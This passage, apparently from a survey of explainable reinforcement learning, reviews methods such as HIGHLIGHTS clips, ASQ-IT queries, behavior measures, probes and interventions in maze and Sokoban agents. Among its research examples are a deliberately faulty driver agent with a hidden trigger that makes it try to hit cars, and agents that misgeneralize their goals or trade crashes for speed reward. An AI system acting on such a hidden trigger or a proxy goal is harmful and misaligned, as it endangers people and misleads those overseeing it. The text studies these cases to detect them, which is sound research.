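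A large tree doesn't show that a skill is complicated either. VIPER and DAgger both produced trees that play Pong perfectly, but VIPER's had a tenth as many nodes, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that even VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance of size and performance. The half-cheetah tree may be huge because it has to approximate smooth movements in steps. Kohler and colleagues note that linear policies can control such robots. The half-cheetah has 17 inputs and 6 outputs, so a linear policy for it needs about 100 weights, compared with the tree's 9,757 nodes, although 100 weights are not easy to read.

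The language a program is written in sets a similar limit. *DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs, may produce a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs a construct its language lacks, such as a loop. A richer language could express that strategy in a short program, but there would also be many more programs to search.

Each of these results shows only that a given search in a given language didn't find a short description of a particular skill, so one may still exist. Rudin allows that some high-stakes tasks may need an opaque model but says she has found no such task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Much of the data in those fields consists of records whose entries already mean something to people, unlike the pixels in a camera image.

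## Explaining behavior that recurs across episodes

A policy too long for anyone to read may still produce habits that people can recognize. Passengers may want to know how a self-driving car usually treats cyclists, and even an accurate account of one swerve doesn't tell them that. On this view, people need to understand what an agent tends to do. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, in *Summarizing agent strategies*, consider summarizing an agent's strategy a key capability that current systems lack. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that people who choose between agents, or decide when to let one act alone, have to anticipate what those agents will do in situations that haven't come up yet.

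Some faults exist only as patterns across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that has millions of songs and works well, except that it plays "The Final Countdown" by Europe for 10% of queries. The song is a fine choice each time, so the operators want to know why it comes up so often rather than why it was chosen in any single case.

The example is most convincing if the recommender picks songs at random and gives this one a 10% chance regardless of the query. Suppose instead that it always plays the song when a query mentions the 1980s, and a tenth of queries do. Explaining one of those choices could reveal the cause, but someone would still have to notice the pattern to know that the choice was worth asking about.

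### Clips of critical moments

The obvious way to learn an agent's habits is to watch it, but a self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic. HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's algorithm, picks short clips from simulations of the agent. It scores each state by its *importance*, the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this equals the weight that VIPER gives the state. The following invented example gives a car's Q-values in three states.

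| State | Stay in lane | Change lanes | Brake | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Slow truck ahead | 38 | 46 | 40 | 8 |
| Another car cuts in | −60 | 20 | 35 | 95 |

If the summary has room for one clip, it shows the car braking when another car cuts in. If it has room for two, it also shows the car passing the truck.

The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if the new state is more important. Each clip also includes the states around the important one, because a single frame is hard to interpret without context. For Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each, with 29 states before the important one and 10 after it. The best agent's clips showed it escaping ghosts and eating the power pellets that let it eat the ghosts. In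 user tests, people were better at picking the stronger of two agents from such clips than from random ones.

The most important states may all look alike. Suppose the summary contains the cut-in and the truck, and then a second car cuts in, with an importance of 90. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the truck and show two nearly identical scenes. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the importance of each new state with that of the most similar state in the summary. It would keep the truck because the second cut-in's importance is lower than the first's, which is 95.

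### What the clips leave out

The car in the example changes lanes even on an empty road, because its Q-value for doing so is 1 point higher. A passenger might sit through this weaving for most of every trip and find it the most annoying thing about the car. But it has little effect on the car's return, so the state scores only 4 and stays out of the summary. The lead-in to another clip might show some weaving, but the viewer couldn't tell whether the car does it all the time. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a summary should tell people how likely each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight.

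Clips of critical moments can also make a good agent and a poor one look the same, because two agents may act alike in the important states but differ greatly in overall ability, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out. If the agents' summaries differ, the clips may show different situations, so the viewer doesn't learn what either agent would have done in the other's place. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that clips chosen for a large gap in Q-values tend to show the agent at its best, and proposes further criteria for choosing them.

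Another weakness is that the importance scores come from the agent's own Q-values. A car that has never learned what happens when it hits a pedestrian may assign similar values to braking and driving on when somebody steps into the road. The gap between the values is then small, so the summary omits the situation in which the car is most dangerous. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

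The formula also works poorly when an agent has many actions, since one of them is nearly always terrible. If the car in the example could also steer off the road, at a Q-value of −100, the empty road would have an importance of 151 and the cut-in 135. The empty road would then rank first because of an action the car would never take.

### Asking for a scene

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects the scenes people see, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users ask for the scenes they want. In a simulated highway, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. After watching a few, the user might add that the car must stay behind another vehicle throughout.

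The system searches a library of recorded simulations. An expert first writes a set of *predicates*, small functions that return true or false for each frame, such as "lane-1" or "behind" (the agent is behind another car). The user picks predicates from menus for the start of the clip, the end, and what happens in between. The system turns these choices into a formula of *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences. The second highway request becomes

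lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame on" and U means "until". A program reads through a recording until it reaches the end of a matching stretch, then reads backwards to find where the stretch begins. This search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than producing the video.

Amitai and colleagues first let people type requests freely, but many were too vague for a formal system. One such request, for an agent playing the video game Frogger, was "The Frog can hop away from vehicles". The menus that replaced free typing still allow 30,000 queries for the highway and almost 11 billion for Frogger. The researchers noticed that the frog sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user can investigate by asking for clips in which it moves down although the way ahead is clear.

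Queries let people test a guess about what triggers a behavior. The researchers built a faulty driver that behaves normally until it is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tries to hit other cars. A user who suspects this trigger can ask for clips that start with both conditions, then for clips with only one. People who searched for the trigger in HIGHLIGHTS clips complained that these tended to show the moments close to a crash but not necessarily what triggered it.

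The choice of query can bias what the user sees, because the system returns only clips that match. Amitai and colleagues suggest that a user assessing how well the frog crosses the road might ask for clips that start before the road and end before the river. That query leaves out every attempt in which a car hits the frog on the road, so even a bad agent would look competent. The user would need a second query to see the failures, and a few clips of each kind still wouldn't show how often the frog fails.

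Predicates are also either true or false, so they can't express how close the car gets to others or how sharply it brakes. Participants asked for control over speed and distance, and the researchers would like users to be able to ask for "risky" behavior. Users have to know what to look for, so the researchers suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and using queries once something looks odd.

### Replaying a similar moment

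A *dataset similarity explanation* takes the moment the user is looking at, finds a similar observation from the agent's training, and plays a video of what the agent did next (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*). Like the lists of expected rewards from temporal reward decomposition, the video concerns the agent's future, but it shows actual play, so the viewer doesn't need to know what a reward is.

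The video shows what the agent did once, in a situation that only resembles the present one. If the recording comes from early in training, it may also show a policy the agent no longer follows. Even a representative replay can fit more than one tendency. In a test with four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each trained towards a different goal, people who saw these replays picked the right goal 53.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They recognized the agent trained to eat dots slightly less often than they mistook it for the one trained to eat energy pills and ghosts. An agent on its way to a ghost also eats dots, and one clip may be too short to tell the two agents apart.

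### Behavior as a number

People who watch clips have to judge for themselves how strong a habit is. Rachum and colleagues want to measure it. They complain that researchers in the field use the word "behavior" without a formal definition, sometimes as a synonym for the whole policy. Their own account starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to be a smoker is to be likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe in certain conditions. From this they derive four properties:

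- **Action-based:** a behavior consists of actions the agent tends to choose.
- **Recurring:** it happens in more than one episode.
- **Graded:** a policy can show it strongly, weakly or anything in between.
- **Scoped:** it concerns only some states, or only some aspects of the agent's actions.

One example is a warehouse robot that "plays chicken" by moving too fast towards human workers. It speeds up in separate incidents, with varying frequency and speed, and only when heading towards somebody. An explanation of one incident might depend on details peculiar to that incident. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover how the robot stacks boxes and scans barcodes, which are irrelevant to the problem.

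A *behavior measure* is a function m that gives every policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behavior more strongly. The measures in the paper's examples mostly average some function g of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations D:

m(π) = E_{o∼D}[g(π(· | o))]

For tailgating, D contains observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead, and g is the probability that the car does anything other than slow down. If D has two observations and the car slows down with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other, the measure is (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4.

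A natural measure of the recommender's habit is its average probability of playing "The Final Countdown" over a fixed sample of queries. This average is 0.1 if the song has a 10% chance of playing on every query, but also if it is certain to play on a tenth of the queries and never plays on the rest. The measure therefore shows how strong the habit is but doesn't distinguish between these two patterns.

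Contrastive questions fit the same form. "Why does the car overtake rather than stay in its lane?" becomes "Why is m high?", where m is the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying.

These measures use only the probabilities of actions, not their results, so researchers can compute the tailgating score without simulating any driving, and chance events on the road don't affect it. They can also compute the score's gradient, which should let them apply existing attribution methods to it.

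The formal definition is looser than the four properties, though, because it allows *any* function from policies to numbers, including one that assigns every policy the same number. Rachum and colleagues describe expected return as a measure over policies, although return depends on what happens after the agent acts. Whoever writes a measure still has to check that it describes a behavior.

### A highway agent that crashes more as it improves

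Rachum and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a simulated four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles. The agent can move left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At each step it receives up to 0.4 points for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. The speed reward is zero at 20 meters per second or below and reaches its maximum at 30. A crash subtracts 1 point and ends the episode.

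The agent first learned to avoid crashes. Over the first million steps of training it slowed down and moved towards the rightmost lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it kept to that lane more often, and the score reached 0.85. After that, it learned to speed up and crashed more often.

According to the researchers, the agent gained more reward by driving fast than it lost by crashing. In the rightmost lane, driving at 30 meters per second instead of 20 raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.5 per step, so the agent can earn a higher return even with a few more crashes. They drew this explanation from the reward and the training curves, and they consider it an easy case. Retraining the agent with a smaller reward for speed would test the explanation.

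They then define a measure for the collision behavior. From recorded driving, they picked six observations in which the agent took an action that led to a crash two steps later. The action was "left" in two of them, "right" in two and "faster" in two. In both of the "faster" observations, another car is ahead in the same lane. The measure averages the probability of the fatal action within each pair and then averages the three results:

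m_c(π) = ⅓ × (average π(left) + average π(right) + average π(faster))

Suppose a policy chooses "left" with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 in the first pair, "right" with 0.2 and 0.4 in the second, and "faster" with 0.5 and 0.5 in the third. The averages for the three pairs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, so m_c is 0.5. Because the observations stay the same, researchers can compute m_c at every stage of training and compare the results.

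The number measures how likely a policy is to repeat six particular mistakes. An agent could avoid all six and still crash regularly in other ways. Rachum and colleagues say this is only one of many overlapping ways to express the behavior.

### The choice of observations

The six observations are picked by hand, and a different choice could give a different answer. Rachum and colleagues illustrate this with overtaking. One car may move left when the vehicle ahead is 20 meters away, and another at 10 meters. Both overtake, but a measure based only on the 20-meter observation would give the second car a misleadingly low score.

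Policies also visit different states. After long training, a network's output can become arbitrary in situations that its policy never encounters. A very cautious driver might never get close enough to another car to face any of the six observations, yet its network would still output probabilities for them. If the probability of "faster" happened to be high, m_c would be high for a car that never crashes. Marginal Shapley values have a similar problem. Reweighting the observations by how often the policy would encounter them might fix this.

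Many behaviors also take several steps. To overtake, a car has to move left, speed up and move back to the right. Suppose a measure averages the probabilities of these three actions, each in its own observation. A car that always makes both lane changes but never speeds up would score 0.67, even though it never overtakes. Rachum and colleagues suggest building such a measure from smaller behaviors joined by temporal logic, the kind of language that ASQ-IT uses for its queries. They believe these problems are solvable, but with measures far more complex than the ones they demonstrate.

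A program can also find the patterns itself. Rishav and colleagues (2025) group recorded stretches of play into recurring behaviors and explain an action by the behavior it belongs to. Their method saves people from having to choose observations, but, as Rachum and colleagues note, it doesn't let a user specify which behavior to explain. This makes it less suitable for the operators of the music recommender, who already know which behavior they want explained.

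Measuring a behavior doesn't explain it either. A score of 0.1 would confirm the operators' complaint about the song, but it wouldn't identify what in the training data or the inputs caused the behavior. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to look for such causes but implement none of them, so the collision measure still comes without an explanation that anyone could check.

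## Explaining from inside the network

Measuring an agent's tailgating or crashing doesn't show what in its network produces that behavior. Black-box methods can't distinguish an agent that predicts where its actions lead from one that behaves the same way without predicting, although the two might act very differently in situations neither saw in training.

Researchers who look inside the network want to tell such agents apart. They hold that the reason for an action is the computation that produced it, so an explanation should identify what the network represents and how it uses that to choose an action. They can test an explanation directly by changing the part of the network it refers to and checking whether the agent acts differently.

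### Probes and interventions

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. In networks that process images or boards, a layer's activations often form a stack of grids, each called a *channel*, and each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the image or board.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the situation from the activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies them by the activations g, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest score:

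score_k = w_k · g

Suppose one square of a board has the activations (1, 0.5). The probe's weights are (1, 0) for "a box will move right from here" and (0, 1) for "no box will move from here". The scores are 1 and 0.5, so the probe predicts a move to the right. If such predictions are usually correct in new games, the activations contain information about future moves, though the network may not use it.

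A *causal intervention* tests whether the agent uses the information the probe finds. Researchers change some activations while the network is running and let it finish the calculation from there. In the example, adding (0, 1) turns the activations into (1, 1.5), and the probe now predicts that no box will move. That change follows from arithmetic, so the test is whether the agent then leaves the box alone.

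*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts such evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Predicting moves from activations is association, so a successful probe can't by itself establish why an agent acts.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent's performance in training can reveal little about what it has learned. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of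 the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent still acts capably in new conditions but appears to pursue a different reward from the one in training. They also trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests with keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

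"Appears to pursue" needs a definition that doesn't depend on an observer's impression. Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a recorded path τ. Either something that pursues a reward produced the path, with probability p_agt(τ), or a fixed rule for acting did, with probability p_dev(τ). Each probability is an average over many possible rewards or rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward is low in the new conditions and, on average,

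p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tested the definition on a small grid. The calculated probability that a policy was pursuing a reward was above 99.9% for one that walked to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck because its starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun relies on experiments with the agent.

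The number of coins an agent collects is weak evidence about its goal, because an agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only be due to greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But a designer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before thinking to vary it.

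Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the network that estimates values during training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and didn't discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. They then built an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall, while the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. An explanation based on the critic's estimates would therefore have given the wrong reason for the actor's moves. These tests didn't show where in the actor the tendency to go right is located.

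### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at a similar agent, a network of 3.5 million weights trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

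The researchers first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, they looked at the square where the paths to the two separate. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so when the walk is equally long, the agent is more likely to go to cheese that is closer in a straight line.

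About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected pictures of these grids and found eleven channels with high activations at the location of the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the deciding square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests they also carry other information.

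The researchers could redirect the agent by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square, which allows comparisons between paths of different lengths. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Even the higher figure is modest, since it would give the agent about a 3% chance (0.695¹⁰) of following a ten-move path without a wrong move. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent better than any edit did, and the researchers conclude that the network has other ways of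 tracking cheese that they didn't find.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Knowing where an agent is heading doesn't explain how it chooses a route. Researchers have studied route choice most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that its design includes no separate component for predicting the next state. Yet DRC agents solve more levels when they have extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would. The researchers asked whether the agent plans or relies on elaborate rules of thumb. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by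 their predicted consequences and acts on the result.

The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. Every position in a channel corresponds to a square of the 8-by-8 board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and the researchers call each run a *tick*.

They looked for two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does.
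- **Box push direction:** in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

The correct answers are known only once the level is over. The researchers recorded the agent in 3,000 levels, trained linear probes to predict the answers from its activations, and tested the probes on another 1,000 levels. They also trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, to check whether a probe could work out the plan on its own. The table gives scores for the four box directions, using the network's second layer. The score, F1, combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.

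| What the probe receives | One square | Nine squares (3 by 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 0 to 0.31 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| The network's activations | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.94 |

The activations at a square are thus a good guide to what will happen on it, and adding its neighbors' activations helps little. Scores for predicting the agent's own steps were lower, at about 0.82 in the same layer.

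Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent's plan might be a list of its moves one to ten steps ahead. Linear probes predicted these moves only slightly better from the agent's activations than from the board. The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't plan in this way, but the result rules out only a list that a linear probe could read.

### How the plan changes

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over the first few ticks, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several can grow at once.

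The agent's planned routes also change if they don't work. In one level, the first route pushed a box down into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In other levels, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, and then one of them switched to another. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the route changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

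The researchers designed these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such revisions happen. Two broader tests support the same account. In one, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks.

They also built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, where the obvious first push would block the entrance. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting. With a corridor of 14 squares, it had to wait three steps to solve that many. Unlike a simple rule of thumb, a search that spreads back along the corridor would need more time in a longer one.

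### Forcing the agent to take the long way

The evidence so far does not show that the plan controls the agent's moves, so Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The intervention works like the earlier example with two activations. At every step, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the desired direction to the activations at the start of the long route, until the agent set off along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

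| Layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of cases in most of these tests, so disturbing the short route has some effect by itself. The interventions' effect beyond that is good evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read. The interventions worked less well without the "never" part, especially for the agent's own route.

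Almost any damage to a network can make an agent do worse, so the researchers also tested whether they could make it do better. They used 200 levels that the agent solved only when it had time to wait. Adding part of the correct plan to its activations let it solve such levels without waiting. Whether this worked depended on the layer and on the strength of the change. In the tests on long and short routes, too strong a change also made success less likely, probably because it produced activations unlike the network's normal ones.

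### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and worked out much of its calculation. They didn't need probes to find the plan. After inspecting all 96 channels, they labeled 59 as *path channels*. Each of the simplest path channels represents one direction, and a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in that direction.

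To check these labels, the researchers erased the information the path channels carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't account for the difference.

Some path channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and others, the long-term channels, hold moves up to about 50 steps away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

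The network updates the activation at each square from those at neighboring squares, using small grids of weights called *kernels*. By reading the kernels, Taufeeque and colleagues found how a plan develops:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
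3. Walls produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along a path that has hit a wall, which weakens the path and allows another to grow.
4. If two paths leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the third step by making the negative activations at walls positive. In one level, the planned route then went through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighboring part of a path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is lower because negative activations have other functions in those channels.

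The agent usually takes shorter routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The path channels don't record the length of a route. To demonstrate this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with the same distance left to the target on both. The network chose the longer one. Because the agent loses 0.1 points with every move, an observer could give the plausible but mistaken explanation that it prefers short routes because they lose fewer points. That penalty may explain why training produced this mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't compare the penalties for different routes.

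It also explains why the agent failed on large zig-zag levels. The agent trained on boards 10 squares wide and could solve zig-zag levels up to 15 squares wide. On larger boards, the activations faded before a path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain these activations by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide, but larger increases could make the plan chaotic.

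### Predicting a move and causing it

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that earlier probes found a predictive representation of the plan rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They tested both channel edits and probes on 10,000 moves, trying to make the agent take a different action. For the agent's movements, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and using a probe 20.7%. But for the movements of boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The probes that Bush and colleagues trained also changed the agent's route far more often than random vectors did. A probe can therefore capture much of what the network uses, though imprecisely.

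The account of the channels is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96, and they can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks that they trained separately, so it isn't an accident of one training run, but all five networks have the same design and play the same game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary results for a version of Pac-Man.

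### Chess concepts that people didn't have

Researchers chose the concepts in the Sokoban study by thinking about how a person might plan. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so researchers can use it to test whether a network shares human concepts at all. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became predictable at around the same stage of training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. As with any probe, this shows that the activations contain the information, but not that AlphaZero's moves depend on it.

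*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that people don't already have. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions, and looked for patterns of activation that involve only a few of the network's numbers. They kept a pattern only if another AI agent could learn the concept, which showed that it contained useful information, and if a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human ones indicated that it was new.

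Such a concept has no name, so the researchers taught it with puzzles, positions where the concept matters. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles along with some of the lines of play AlphaZero examines before moving. They got better at solving positions of the same kind.

Unlike steering an agent, this tests whether people can use what researchers found in the network. But only four players took part, and practice with difficult puzzles may help players regardless of which concept the puzzles illustrate. The improvement also doesn't show how much a concept contributed to any particular move. The researchers looked for a single concept behind each plan, and AlphaZero's moves come from its search as well as its network.

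### From a mechanism to an answer

Mazes and Sokoban are unusually favorable cases because the channels line up with the board, so a researcher can overlay the two and see what matches. A language model or a network that drives a car has no such convenient map. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few have led to better performance. The larger zig-zag levels are a modest exception.

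*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an identified computation may be only one of several that jointly produce a behavior, as with the cheese channels. It adds that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not provide reliable control, and that a change that steers one model may fail in another. Concept bottlenecks avoid some of the searching, but they have to be built into the agent before training.

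An explanation from inside the network may also mean little to the person who asked. If a player wants to know why the agent pushed a box down instead of right, telling them that a negative activation spread backwards through a channel doesn't help. "The way right leads into a wall" is a better answer, but anyone looking at the board could have suggested it without examining the network. Studying the network adds a reason to believe that answer, because when researchers reversed the activations at the wall, the planned route went through it.

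## Explanations in words, including the agent's own

Advocates of verbal explanation start from how people explain a move to each other, for example by saying "The way right leads into a wall." People ask for and give reasons in words, in as much detail as the listener needs. Words can express any of the answers described so far, whether an input, a consequence, a cause or a habit. A listener who is still puzzled can ask again, and the explainer can ask which alternative the listener has in mind. Miller found that people fit explanations to what the listener already believes. This supports the advocates' view, since a saliency map looks the same to everyone.

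How far to trust an explanation in words depends on what produced it. A program can fill in sentence templates from the agent's recorded behavior, or a language model can describe another agent. If the agent is itself a language model, it may write out its reasoning before it acts.

### Sentences from templates

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from the people they work with. It works for hand-written rules, learned tables and deep networks. The system looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the states in question from all the others, then translates the formula into a sentence.

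Suppose someone asks the grid robot when it goes right. A person has supplied three predicates, "in the top row", "in the left column" and "in the right column". The robot goes right from two squares:

- **Top left:** in the top row, in the left column, not in the right column.
- **Top middle:** in the top row, not in the left column, not in the right column.

These descriptions differ only in whether the robot is in the left column, so the program drops that predicate. It keeps the other two because the robot goes up from the bottom row and down from the right column. The template then produces "I go right when I am in the top row and not in the right column."

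This sentence can't contradict the states behind it, but templates can still mislead. Suppose the person adds the predicate "the pit is on my right". Two sentences now fit the robot's behavior equally well: "I go up when I am in the bottom row" and "I go up when the pit is on my right". Most people would take the second as the robot's reason, but the robot observes only its row and column, and the program has found only when the robot goes up, not why.

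### Questions about a team

People who use several robots also want to know which robot does what, and in what order. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) answers "why not" questions about teams under central control. It compares two versions of an answer about a blocked path, only one of which includes the fact that two robots have to remove the obstacle together.

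*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extended such answers to teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. These robots share no clock, so their records often don't show which of two tasks came first. Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps robot 2 free a victim, while robot 3 clears a road alone. The fire came before the rescue, because robot 1 did both, but robot 3 could have cleared the road at any point.

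The program draws a diagram of each simulated run, with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. It then uses the diagrams to answer three kinds of question:

- **When do robots 1 and 2 free the victim?** The program finds the conditions that distinguish the rescue from other moments. The fire *must* be out, and the road *may* need to be clear.
- **Why don't they free the victim when only the road is clear?** The program compares this situation with successful rescues and reports what is missing, here that the fire isn't out.
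- **What do the robots do after putting out the fire?** They free the victim, and they *may* clear the road.

For a simulated rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, the program's answers to "when" questions contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. Applying Hayes and Shah's approach to each robot separately and merging the results gave 54 conditions, all presented as certain. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, however, the program found 153 conditions and marked every one as uncertain. Those labels accurately reflect the missing information, but an operator could hardly use a list of 153 conditions that may matter.

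People answered more questions correctly with these explanations than with the merged ones. But the diagrams can't justify the word "must". If the robots happened to put out the fire first in every run, the answer would include "must" even if they could have reached the victim through another door.

### A language model as narrator

Templates only cover questions that their designers foresaw. TalkToAgent, the system Kim and colleagues built for an agent that controls the water in four tanks, accepts questions in the user's own words. Copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, play five roles:

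1. The *coordinator* reads the question and chooses an explanation tool and its settings, such as the time period. It returns an error if no tool fits.
2. The tool, an ordinary program, computes the result. Depending on the question, it estimates Shapley values, splits the expected reward or simulates an alternative.
3. If the tool needs new code, the *coder* writes it and the *evaluator* checks it against the request. When either the code or the check fails, the *debugger* suggests corrections and the coder tries again.
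4. The *explainer* receives the resulting plots, a guide to reading them and a description of the tanks, and writes a short answer.

The system can also turn vague words into numbers. If a user asks what would happen under more conservative control, the coordinator chooses a factor α between 0 and 1, and the tool computes

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α × (agent's actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

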